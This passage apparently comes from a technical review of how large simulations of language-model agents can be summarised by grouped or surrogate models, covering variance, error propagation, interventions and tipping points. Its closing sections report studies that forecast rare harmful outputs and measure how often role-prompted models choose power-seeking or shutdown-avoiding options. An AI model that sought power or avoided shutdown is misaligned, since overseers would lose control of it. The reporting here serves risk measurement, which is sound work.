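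The evidence that models give similar responses to open-ended requests is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that responses from 25 models overlapped heavily, both within and between models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the original work had no human responses for comparison and that its test often counts responses with different ideas as similar. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter test. In their own data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, and changing the prompt increased diversity.

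Whether a persona produces stable behaviour depends on the system, the situation and what the researcher measures. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the total variance in scores, and differences between repeated conversations for about 7%. But the personas were designed to show high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and such large contrasts make a high share easier to reach. *PICon* (2026) asked persona agents the same basic questions in separate sessions, and average consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 across systems. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that the reliability of a single personality measurement for one system, CAMEL, fell from 0.75 to 0.65 when the prompt described a particular situation.

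### Putting the variation back

A simulation can still group agents and add variation that the group average lacks. The most direct way is to give agents richer profiles. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that agents built from people's survey answers had more varied patterns of responses about retirement than agents built from demographic attributes alone. Richer profiles require detailed data on individuals, and they make grouping less efficient because each additional yes-or-no attribute can double the number of archetypes. Adding five such attributes to the New York study's 133 archetypes could produce 4,256. Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail may also make answers more predictable without restoring the differences that no attribute captures.

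Random effects are cheaper. The program draws a number uᵢ for each agent once, keeps it for the whole run, and adds it to the group's tendency to act, a_g(t):

pᵢ(t) = F(a_g(t) + uᵢ)

where F is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability. Agents with a high uᵢ then act more often in every round. The program also has to adjust a_g(t), because F is curved and Jensen's inequality applies. With a standard logistic curve and a group probability of 10%, offsets with a standard deviation of 2 would raise the group's average to about 20%.

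To estimate how large the offsets should be, a researcher needs at least two observations of the same agents. Suppose the researcher queries 200 members of a group in two separate rounds, using each agent's own full prompt, and 10% say yes each time. About two agents will say yes both times if the group has no lasting differences, and 20 will if the same tenth always says yes. The researcher can therefore measure the group's lasting differences with these 400 calls, provided that agents' probabilities stay the same between rounds. Drawing the offsets during the simulation takes no further calls. To reproduce differences between people rather than language-model agents, the researcher needs repeated observations of people.

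Bang and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. In one, they described lasting traits in each persona's prompt, including interest in politics, personal values and issues on which the person departs from their party. In the other, they applied the same traits as numerical offsets to the model's existing answers. They then measured the error in the correlations between answers to different questions, with all versions at about the human level of consistency:

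| Version | Error with Qwen | Error with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and political profile only | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Numerical offsets | 1.74 | 2.46 |
| Traits described in the prompt | 1.65 | 1.70 |

Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The offsets therefore achieved most of the possible improvement with one model and almost none with the other, so they need to be tested on each model.

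Describing the traits worked with both, but it largely defeats the purpose of grouping, because five issues give each profile about 4.6 million possible combinations of traits, so nearly every agent needs its own calls. The method also needs published totals for each answer, preferably by party. Bang and colleagues used individual answers from one survey to choose its settings. The traits affected only the issues named in the prompt.

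A shared shock restores correlation. In each round, the program draws one number b(t) and adds it for all affected agents:

pᵢ(t) = F(a_g(t) + uᵢ + b(t))

Total failures vary more when all groups share a shock than when each group has its own. Suppose the 10,000 agents form 100 equal groups, with a failure correlation of 0.01 inside each group. If every group draws its own shock, the shocks mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of total failures is 14. If all groups share one shock, the standard deviation is 100. A change of language model would usually affect every group. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) found that the choice of model substantially changed how opinions evolved on comparable networks.

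Estimating the size of the shocks requires many separate occasions, because a larger sample on one day still contains only one shock. Sampling 200 agents on each of 20 occasions takes 4,000 calls and gives the standard deviation of the shocks to within about a sixth of its true value at best. The prompts, news or model versions also have to vary between occasions as they would in reality, or there will be no shocks to measure.

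| Addition | What it restores | Data needed | LLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer profiles | Differences linked to the added details | Detailed data on individuals | More at every step, up to one per agent |
| Random effects | Lasting differences without a known cause | Repeated observations of the same agents | About 400 per group in the example, then none |
| Shared shocks | Failures or actions that coincide | Many occasions with different shared conditions | About 4,000 in the example, then none |

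Even a correct correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst cases are. If the failure rate is 0 in half of all runs and 2% in the other half, a run has either no failures or about 200 per 10,000. If the rate is 0.9% in 99 runs out of 100 and 11% in the other, a run usually has about 90 failures per 10,000 but occasionally has about 1,100. Both patterns average about 100 failures per 10,000 and have a correlation of about 0.01. A sample of 20 runs would miss the rare bad run 82% of the time.

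*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail together. When the paper tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model with a single normally distributed shared factor, fitted to the measured correlations, predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but even the lower end of its 90% interval is 1.7 times the prediction. A normally distributed shared factor may therefore reproduce ordinary variation well and still greatly underestimate how often all models fail together.

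## Predictions over many steps and after an intervention

A grouped simulation can predict the right average, spread and correlation for one round and still predict the wrong population after twenty. When it runs on its own, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so errors carry over. This happened in the APS runs, where wrong stored opinions went into later prompts.

Many tests restart the model from recorded data at every step, which keeps its errors from carrying over to the next. They give a model that needs less computation the recorded state of a full reference simulation, compare its prediction with the next recorded state, and then repeat the process from that recorded state. In an autonomous run, the model receives only the initial state and generates everything after it.

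Suppose that 5% of a proposal's remaining opponents become supporters in each round and nobody switches back. A model that predicts no change is right about at least 95% of agents in every one-step test. But after 20 rounds, 64% of the original opponents have switched, and the model misses all of them if it starts from the first round and runs only on its own predictions.

### How errors carry over

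Itkin gives a bound that connects the two kinds of test. Let ε be the largest error that the summary makes in a single step when it starts from the correct state, and e(t) the accumulated error after t steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the summary's own law can stretch the distance between two starting points. Then

e(t+1) ≤ ε + L e(t)

Each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies the old error by at most L. Starting from no error, the total after T steps is at most

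ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

If the summary predicts the share of agents who support a proposal, and ε is one percentage point, the bound in percentage points is:

| Dynamics | L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Amplifying | 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

With damped dynamics, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here two points, however long the run. With neutral dynamics, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. With amplifying dynamics, the bound soon passes 100 points and no longer limits the error. Itkin's rule of thumb is that the one-step error remains informative for about 1/log L steps, or five to six when L is 1.2. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

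The voter model with uniform mixing is neutral, meaning that its expected share of supporters stays the same from one step to the next, so an error of one point remains one point. Other populations damp errors in some states and amplify them in others. In one of Itkin's tests, DeepSeek agents tended to adopt the majority opinion of their peers. Under the fitted response, an error in the size of the majority is multiplied each round by about 1.9 when the group is almost tied and by about 0.2 when it is close to agreement.

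A one-step test measures ε but not L. L depends only on the summary's law, so a researcher can study it without any LLM calls. They can run the summary from pairs of slightly different starting points and check whether the differences shrink or grow.

### Discarded detail returns as memory

Suppose a summary keeps the average opinion x of a population but discards y, the average level of trust recorded in the agents' private notes. In the full simulation, the two change together:

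x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.4 y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 y(t)

The current values of x and y are enough to predict the next ones. Someone who sees only x can work out what y must have been from earlier values of x, which gives

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.2 x(t−1) + 0.1 x(t−2) + 0.05 x(t−3) + …

plus a remainder from the unknown initial value of y, which fades with time. The past has entered the law although the full simulation has no use for it. Earlier opinions help only because they carry information about trust.

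In the 1960s, the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig showed that this happens generally. Removing variables from a system leaves a law with a term for the current state, a term for the past, and a noise-like term that comes from the unknown initial values of the removed variables. How far back the term for the past reaches depends on how long the removed detail lasts. Here the weights halve at each step because half of y carries over. If 90% carried over, the weights would fall by only a tenth per step, and predictions from the summary would require a much longer history.

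Itkin measured how much past interactions affect DeepSeek by giving the model a controlled history of interactions and then having it update an attitude. The current interaction had a weight of 0.27, so the attitude moved 27% of the way towards the position the model had just encountered. Earlier interactions had a combined weight 47% as large, or about 0.13, nearly all of it on the most recent few. An agent at 0 that meets a partner at 1 would therefore move to 0.27 if its earlier partners were at 0, but to about 0.40 if they were at 1.

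This memory came from the history in the prompt, not from grouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how much memory a particular summary would create. But it does mean that two groups with identical current attitudes can change differently over time. A summary of such agents should therefore probably include the last few rounds, though other models and tasks may need more history.

### Better predictions of individuals, uncertain gains for groups

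In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), 9,600 groups of 32 language-model agents spent eight rounds discussing either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona. A network of friendly and unfriendly ties determined whose messages it read, and its prompt showed which kind of tie each message came from.

El and colleagues fitted a surrogate to the changes from one round to the next. With opinions written as +1 and −1, the probability that agent i next holds opinion +1 is

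F( a × sum of friendly neighbours' opinions + b × sum of unfriendly neighbours' opinions + gᵢ )

where F is an S-shaped curve, a and b are fitted weights, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. Physicists use a similar formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours.

Most agents keep their opinion in most rounds, so ordinary accuracy would reward a model for predicting no change. El and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy over four cases, according to whether the agent switched or stayed and which opinion it ended with. A one-step prediction of no change then scores 50%. The table compares their surrogate with one that replaces the neighbours' opinions by the population average, on the maths problems:

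| Language model | Network surrogate, next step | Network surrogate, autonomous run | Average-based surrogate, next step | Average-based surrogate, autonomous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 68.2% | 65.4% | 55.2% |
| Gemma | 80.5% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen | 86.3% | 65.6% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 77.3% | 62.8% | 64.7% | 61.2% |

Knowing who talks to whom improved next-step predictions by 8 to 21 percentage points. In autonomous runs, the advantage fell to less than four points for every model except GPT-4o-mini. It fell less on political statements, where it was 3 to 20 points.

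The surrogate was better at predicting the mix of group outcomes, such as how many groups kept their initial majority and how many reversed it. Its predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths and 5 for politics, although it made too many individual agents switch back and forth.

This accuracy doesn't extend to particular groups. Even when El and colleagues repeated a run with the same language model, personas, network and question, the outcome often differed, so a fair comparison needs several reference runs.

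To find out what information such a surrogate needs, Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of the runs. Each version of the surrogate added something to the one before:

- **No interaction:** the agent's own current and initial opinions, and the number of the round.
- **Population average:** also the average opinion of the group.
- **Neighbours:** also the number and opinions of friendly and unfriendly neighbours.
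- **History:** also the agent's and neighbours' opinions in the previous two rounds.

All four versions test whether a formula can replace the language model. They still track every agent, so they don't test whether a few group totals can replace the population. The 16 settings combined four language models, two types of question and two tests. One test used new questions, and the other used new questions with unfamiliar kinds of network.

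Information about neighbours improved predictions of individuals' next opinions in all 16 settings. On new questions, it also reduced the error in the group's predicted average opinion over an autonomous run by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is equivalent to 1.6 percentage points in the share of agents who agree (95% interval 0.9 to 2.3). When the networks were also new, the estimated gain was slightly smaller and its interval included zero.

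Adding history improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings. But on new questions, the error in the group's average was 0.0005 higher with history than without it, and the interval includes both a small benefit and a small harm. This is consistent with the Mori–Zwanzig argument, because history can help predict the next step and still add little to a forecast in which the surrogate has to generate the history itself.

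Better individual predictions sometimes went with much worse group forecasts. These are the results for Llama agents discussing political statements on unfamiliar networks, where log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

| Version | Log loss for individuals' next opinions | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.224 | 0.171 |
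| Population average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Neighbours | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The ranking is exactly reversed. An error of 0.531 means the predicted share of agents who agree was off by about 27 percentage points. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because it was so clear, and the neighbour version forecast the group better than the average-based one in 14 of the 16 settings. Its forecasts could still be poor, with an error of about 0.49 for Qwen agents on maths problems.

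A calculation from Itkin's formulas shows that a good one-step score guarantees little over many steps. The error in the predicted share is at most √(D/2), where D is the sum of the excess log loss of every decision in the run. If the excess is only 0.01 per decision, 32 agents over eight rounds give D = 2.56 and a bound of 113 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 10 points would require an excess of about 0.00008 per decision. These figures assume that agents' next moves are independent once their history is known, and any correlation adds to D.

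Another group of experiments suggests why ignoring interaction can work. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), agents from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families exchanged posts on contested topics. Probine and colleagues fitted formulas that predict an agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' current opinions, its initial opinion, and a fixed opinion that the language model tends towards on that topic. Including the fixed opinion reduced the accumulated error in the predicted population average by up to 88%.

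Such a pull damps errors. If the fixed and initial opinions together have 30% of the weight, at least 30% of any error disappears in the next step. A surrogate that wrongly models the pull as the influence of neighbours may instead feed its errors back into the group. This could explain the Llama result, although Probine and colleagues didn't analyse those runs.

In a further test, Itkin collected new discussions of 24 political and social statements, let the surrogates observe the first three rounds, and scored their forecasts of the next three. Adding history now reduced the squared error by 12% for Qwen. But the test did not confirm earlier signs that history improved forecasts from the initial state for Qwen and worsened them for Gemma.

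A much simpler model did far better for Qwen. It used only the probability that an agent who agrees now will agree in the next round, and the probability that an agent who disagrees now will agree in the next round. When both were estimated from the observed rounds, the model's squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.144 for a neighbour-based surrogate whose general tendency to agree had been adjusted to the same rounds. For Gemma, neither model had a robust advantage.

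The simple model is lumpable because it treats all agents with the same current opinion alike. Itkin's program tracked every agent, although the number who agree would have been enough to run it. This is encouraging for grouping, but the model needed three real rounds before it could forecast, and a forecast three rounds ahead is little evidence of how well it would predict long runs.

### Replacing the language model in stages

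Guan and colleagues tested the Light Society surrogate by simulating the spread of an opinion among 10,000 agents five times, with the surrogate making 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions. The 0% run was the full reference simulation, and the 100% run had no language model to correct the surrogate's errors.

In all five runs, the share of agents who agreed with the statement fell and then recovered, with nearly the same turning points. A surrogate that only returned the average answer would probably not reproduce this pattern. However, Guan and colleagues describe the similarity as qualitative and do not quantify the remaining difference.

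The design also limited how far errors could spread. A fifth of the agents were influencers who tried to persuade the others, and only the others changed their opinions. An error in one agent's opinion could affect that agent's later decisions, but not other agents' opinions. The same surrogate might do worse in a population where everyone can influence everyone else.

### When a new policy changes the responses

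So far, the rules have stayed the same throughout each run. Researchers often build simulations to predict what happens when the rules change. A model fitted to past behaviour can fail at this even if it forecasts well under the old rules.

The best-known version of this argument is by the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Prices and wages tend to rise faster when the economy is booming, but this doesn't mean that permanently higher inflation would produce a permanent boom. Firms and workers set prices and wages partly according to the inflation they expect. Once high inflation becomes the policy, they expect it, and the old relationship no longer holds. Lucas considered the problem minor for short-term forecasts but fundamental for comparisons between policies.

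The same problem arises with groups. Suppose a rule requires masks, and all 1,000 agents in a group wear one with probability 90%. For 600 of them the reason is the rule, and for the other 400 it is fear of infection. Data on mask wearing collected under the rule can't distinguish the two kinds of agent. If the government repeals the rule, the probability might fall to 20% for the first kind and stay at 90% for the second, so about 480 agents would still wear masks. If a single agent represented the whole group, the prediction would be about 200 with an agent of the first kind and 900 with one of the second.

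An intervention on a merged category can also be ambiguous. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of two insurance plans that an analyst groups together as "cheap". If one approves 90% of claims and the other 10%, and customers choose them equally often, a cheap plan appears to give a 50% chance of approval. But if one company sells the first plan to nine in ten of its customers and the second to the rest, their overall chance is 82%. The effect of "choosing a cheap plan" depends on how many customers choose each plan, and a policy can change that mix.

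Unlike economists, researchers who simulate language-model agents can put a hypothetical policy into the prompt and see how the agents respond before running the simulation. The policy doesn't change how a fixed language model responds to any given prompt. But a surrogate or grouping fitted to only some of the possible prompts can fail under a new policy.

### Surrogates that have to agree under intervention

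*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) extends the central test of coarse-graining to interventions. Intervening in the full simulation and then summarising it should give the same distribution of results as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the surrogate. This has to hold for every intervention the policymaker is considering.

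Exact agreement is rarely possible, so Dyer and colleagues train the surrogate to minimise the average error over a chosen set of interventions. They also train a translation between the two models, because an infection probability in the full simulation may correspond to a different rate in the surrogate. The error for one policy can still be large when the average is low.

Their test used an epidemic among agents on a grid, who could catch the disease only from adjacent agents. A lockdown stopped all new infections for five steps. The surrogates tracked only the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered agents. One used the standard epidemic equations, another a neural network, and a hybrid combined the two. Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate once without lockdowns and once with a mixture of runs that included them. The errors below are mean squared errors in the units of the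 paper:

| Surrogate | Mixed test, trained without lockdowns | Mixed test, trained with them | Test without lockdowns, trained without them | Test without lockdowns, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Neural network | 49.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid | 18.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A model's accuracy without lockdowns was a poor guide to its accuracy with them. The neural network trained without lockdowns was nearly as accurate as the hybrid in runs without them, but had by far the largest error when the test included lockdowns. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the full simulation the lockdown reduced them.

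Training on lockdowns made forecasts of ordinary runs less accurate. Dyer and colleagues call the loss minor. That is fair for the two surrogates with a neural network, whose errors rose by about 40%, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled, probably because they were too rigid to fit both kinds of run.

The agents in this test followed fixed rules and didn't change their behaviour in response to the lockdown. The surrogates failed only because the infection probability never changed during any run in their training data. Agents that also reconsider their decisions would add the problem Lucas described.

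A description in terms of goals may predict behaviour after an intervention better than one in terms of rates. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a similar test to ask when several agents can be modelled as one. Their example is a learning system made up of a critic, which learns to predict rewards, and an actor, which chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but together they behave as if they did. An observer who models the pair as a single reward-seeker can predict that it will act differently if the reward changes, which the observer could not predict from a record of its past actions.

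The members of such a group don't have to behave alike, so this differs from grouping agents by similar response profiles. The grouping is useful only if the goal is specific. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, any behaviour is consistent with a goal under which all outcomes are equally good, but knowing that an agent has such a goal doesn't help predict what it will do.

### When to form new groups

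Economists sometimes keep using old estimates if a policy change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that people may take a long time to notice a modest change, so their past responses remain a reasonable guide for a while. The argument is weaker for language-model agents, because they can all learn of the new policy at once from a prompt. Small changes in wording can also matter, as in the letter game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt.

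A researcher deciding whether to keep the groups should therefore check whether the agents now face situations outside the range tested. The size of the policy is a poor guide. A new rule, a different language model or a rewritten prompt can take agents outside that range, and so can the simulation itself, for example if infections rise far above any level in the test scenarios. If the interaction network changes, the groups may need revision even when every agent's response profile stays the same.

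Before simulating a new policy, the researcher can query a random sample of agents from each group under that policy. If a group's average response has changed but its members still respond alike, re-estimating the group's rate is enough. If its members now respond differently from one another, the researcher needs to divide the group.

One answer per agent can't distinguish these cases, just as one round of data can't reveal lasting differences. If the researcher in the mask example asks 50 agents twice after the repeal, about 37 will give the same answer both times in the split group, compared with about 25 if every member wears a mask with probability 48%. (With deterministic decoding, the researcher would have to vary the situation slightly between the two questions.)

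Dividing a group also requires information about its members. A program that has kept each agent's profile, state and memory can regroup the agents in the middle of a run. If it has kept only the group's totals, it can't assign agents to the new groups and has to restart from an earlier point where it still had individual records.

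## Rare behaviour and tipping points

Querying 50 members of a group can reveal that the group has split in half, but it will almost certainly miss a behaviour that only one member in ten thousand shows. Such rare behaviour can still determine what happens to a population. It may spread, so that a tiny initial difference becomes a huge one. It can also do serious damage while staying rare, as when one agent in a million leaks a password.

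### One person's threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed the first case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person in a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and that number is the person's threshold. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins next, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

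If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start rioting, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would stop at one person. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

To see what grouping would predict, sort each crowd into ten groups of ten people with similar thresholds:

| Method | Rioters in the first crowd | Rioters in the second crowd |
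|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 100 | 1 |
| One person with the average threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Ten groups, each with its average threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Ten groups, each represented by its most willing member | 100 | 100 |

Both crowds have the same number of people in each range of ten thresholds, so any method that uses only those numbers must be wrong about at least one crowd. A random sample of 20 people would have only a one-in-five chance of including the person whose threshold changed.

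For a given set of thresholds, the current number of rioters determines the next. If n people riot now, the next total is the number of people whose threshold is at most n. But the modeller has to know every threshold to write down this rule, and grouping removes that detail.

The outcome would depend less on one person if people sometimes joined at random. If everyone had an extra 1% chance of joining in each round, someone in the second crowd would probably do so in the first round or two, and the riot would then spread to everybody. But Granovetter showed that a small change in the spread of thresholds can matter as much as one person's threshold. In a large crowd with normally distributed thresholds that average 25% of the crowd, the riot stops at about 4% if the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, but nearly everyone joins if it is 12.5. A summary that divided this crowd into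 ten equal groups and gave each its correct average threshold would not show this change either. Even the most willing group would have an average threshold of about 3%, so nobody would start.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for tipping points among language-model agents. Randomly paired agents chose between the letters M and Q, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. At the start, every agent remembered only encounters in which both players had used the same letter. The researchers then made some agents use the other letter every time and counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest:

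| Model | Agents | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the population stayed mixed. The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents gave up Q without any outside pressure. The paper cites a similar experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%. A researcher who assumed that figure for language models could be far too high or far too low. The exact numbers are uncertain because each comes from ten runs or fewer.

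The Llama 3 population shows how grouping can go wrong. All 48 agents run the same model and start with a shared convention, so a program might put them in one group. If one of the 47 ordinary agents represents the group, Q survives, but if the committed agent represents it, everyone switches at once. Giving the committed agent its own group solves the problem. Because the agents meet at random, the program could then represent the other 47 exactly by counting how many have each possible memory.

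Testing agents in isolation would not have revealed which letter was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 agents without memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 populations that started without a convention settled on M. The preference appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M with probability 0.85, but an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q with probability only 0.45. A response profile would have to include such histories to reveal this preference.

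The share of agents needed to tip a small population may not be the same in a large one. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can overturn agents' individual preferences and that such effects change nonlinearly with group size. The minority's place in the network matters too. When Cau and colleagues started debates with minorities of 10% to 30%, the effect of the imbalance depended partly on how strongly agents with similar opinions were linked.

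### When a majority grows

A few agents can tip a population even if none of them is committed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. Let m be the lead of one option, meaning its share minus the other's, so that m runs from −1 to 1. An agent that sees everyone's opinions chooses that option with probability

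½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. In a large population the next lead is therefore tanh(βm), and a lead can last only if

m = tanh(βm)

For small leads, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm. If β is below 1, every lead shrinks and the population returns to an even split. If β is above 1, a small lead grows until the curve flattens. The population ends at 50 to 50 when β is 0.9, at about 75 to 25 when β is 1.1, and at about 97 to 3 when β is 1.9. The DeepSeek agents whose errors nearly doubled each round when opinions were almost tied had a β of roughly 1.9.

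When β is above 1, small chance differences at the start decide which option wins. If 1,000 agents first choose at random, the leading option typically has only about 516 supporters. A grouped simulation can correctly predict that one option will win by a wide margin and still have no better than an even chance of predicting which one.

The equation treats the two options as equally attractive. In the discussions El and colleagues simulated, agents also had their own leanings. For two of the four models, an initial majority weakened or lost its lead in 11% to 12% of groups.

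The majority force depends on the model and, for some models, falls as the group grows. Once it drops below 1, the population no longer reaches agreement. Itkin estimated this limit for several models by asking them to respond to lists of opinions of different lengths. The published limits below are from ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, which reports on the later journal version of the work by De Marzo and colleagues:

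| Model | Published limit | Itkin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3; Itkin used 3.3) | about 30 agents | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 or more | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | no limit found |

The two sets of numbers differ greatly, and Itkin doesn't claim to match the published ones. The division between models with and without a limit is more credible than any particular size.

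The equation does not include group size, so the limit must come from how agents respond to a longer list. Itkin argues that some models misread longer lists. All the models recognised a 75 to 25 majority at every length, but GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama became worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grew. GPT-4o's decline disappeared when the prompt also gave the number of agents on each side.

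In a further check that asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did not get worse as the group grew. Itkin counts this as support. But if the model had to read the same long list, the result suggests that GPT-4o can read the list when asked to and fails to use it when choosing an opinion.

Either way, the tally experiment suggests that summarising a population inside the prompt is risky. Replacing a thousand opinions with two totals makes the prompt much shorter, but it can also raise β from below 1 to above 1. The summarised simulation would then reach a consensus that the full reference simulation never reaches.

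### What an empty sample rules out

Acts that don't spread raise a simpler problem, which is that a sample may contain none of them. Suppose a share p of all agents would commit some act. A random sample of n agents contains no case with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a sample contains no case, one can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

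With the budget they used for ten million agents, Zheng and colleagues could have fully simulated about 26,000 of them. If none of the 26,000 did anything harmful, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 26,000, or about 1,150 agents in ten million. Lowering that limit to ten agents would take a random sample of about 2.6 million.

The rule requires a random sample. Representatives don't qualify, because a program chooses them for being typical, so finding no case among them is weak evidence about the other agents. The limit also applies only to the conditions when the sample was taken, so it doesn't cover failures whose shared cause was absent then.

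With LLM archetypes, querying each group only a few times produces very large errors for rare acts. If one agent in a thousand would commit the act, about 63 agents in a group of 63,000 should act. In 99.7% of cases, three queries all return "no" and nobody acts. Otherwise, almost always, one of the three returns "yes", the estimated probability is one third, and about 21,000 agents act.

### Forecasting from the highest risks

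An agent that has not done something may still have been close to doing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast behaviour that never occurs in the sample. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even if it is tiny. They then base the forecast on how fast the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows.

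The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. For the ten highest scores, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each one. Extending the line gives the score that one query in a million should exceed. The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, the upper tail is close to such a line.

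The exponent of the highest probability therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behaviour and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably never see the behaviour, although some users would see it regularly.

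Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

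Another of their experiments is closer to a population of agents. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles, and measured how likely each version was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They then forecast how many versions would choose such an option more often than not, using samples in which none did. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, and the simpler method's by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is a large error, but the samples alone would have given only an upper limit.

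Measuring tiny probabilities can take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. They then give each answer less weight according to how much rarer it is in the original model. This cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and 500 were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

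They also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but the test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a sample and a set to be forecast, so nearly every question had rewordings in both, and the set to be forecast was only 2.3 times as large as the sample.

The method of Jones and colleagues did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts fail if the tail isn't straight, or if the riskiest cases are of a kind missing from the sample. In one of their constructed examples, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, and the common prompts carried little information about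 them.

The same would happen with a committed or compromised agent. It doesn't lie further along the line that describes ordinary agents, so extending that line won't predict it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst cases fit the forecast, which only someone who controls the model can do. On the toxic prompts, a version of this retraining that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

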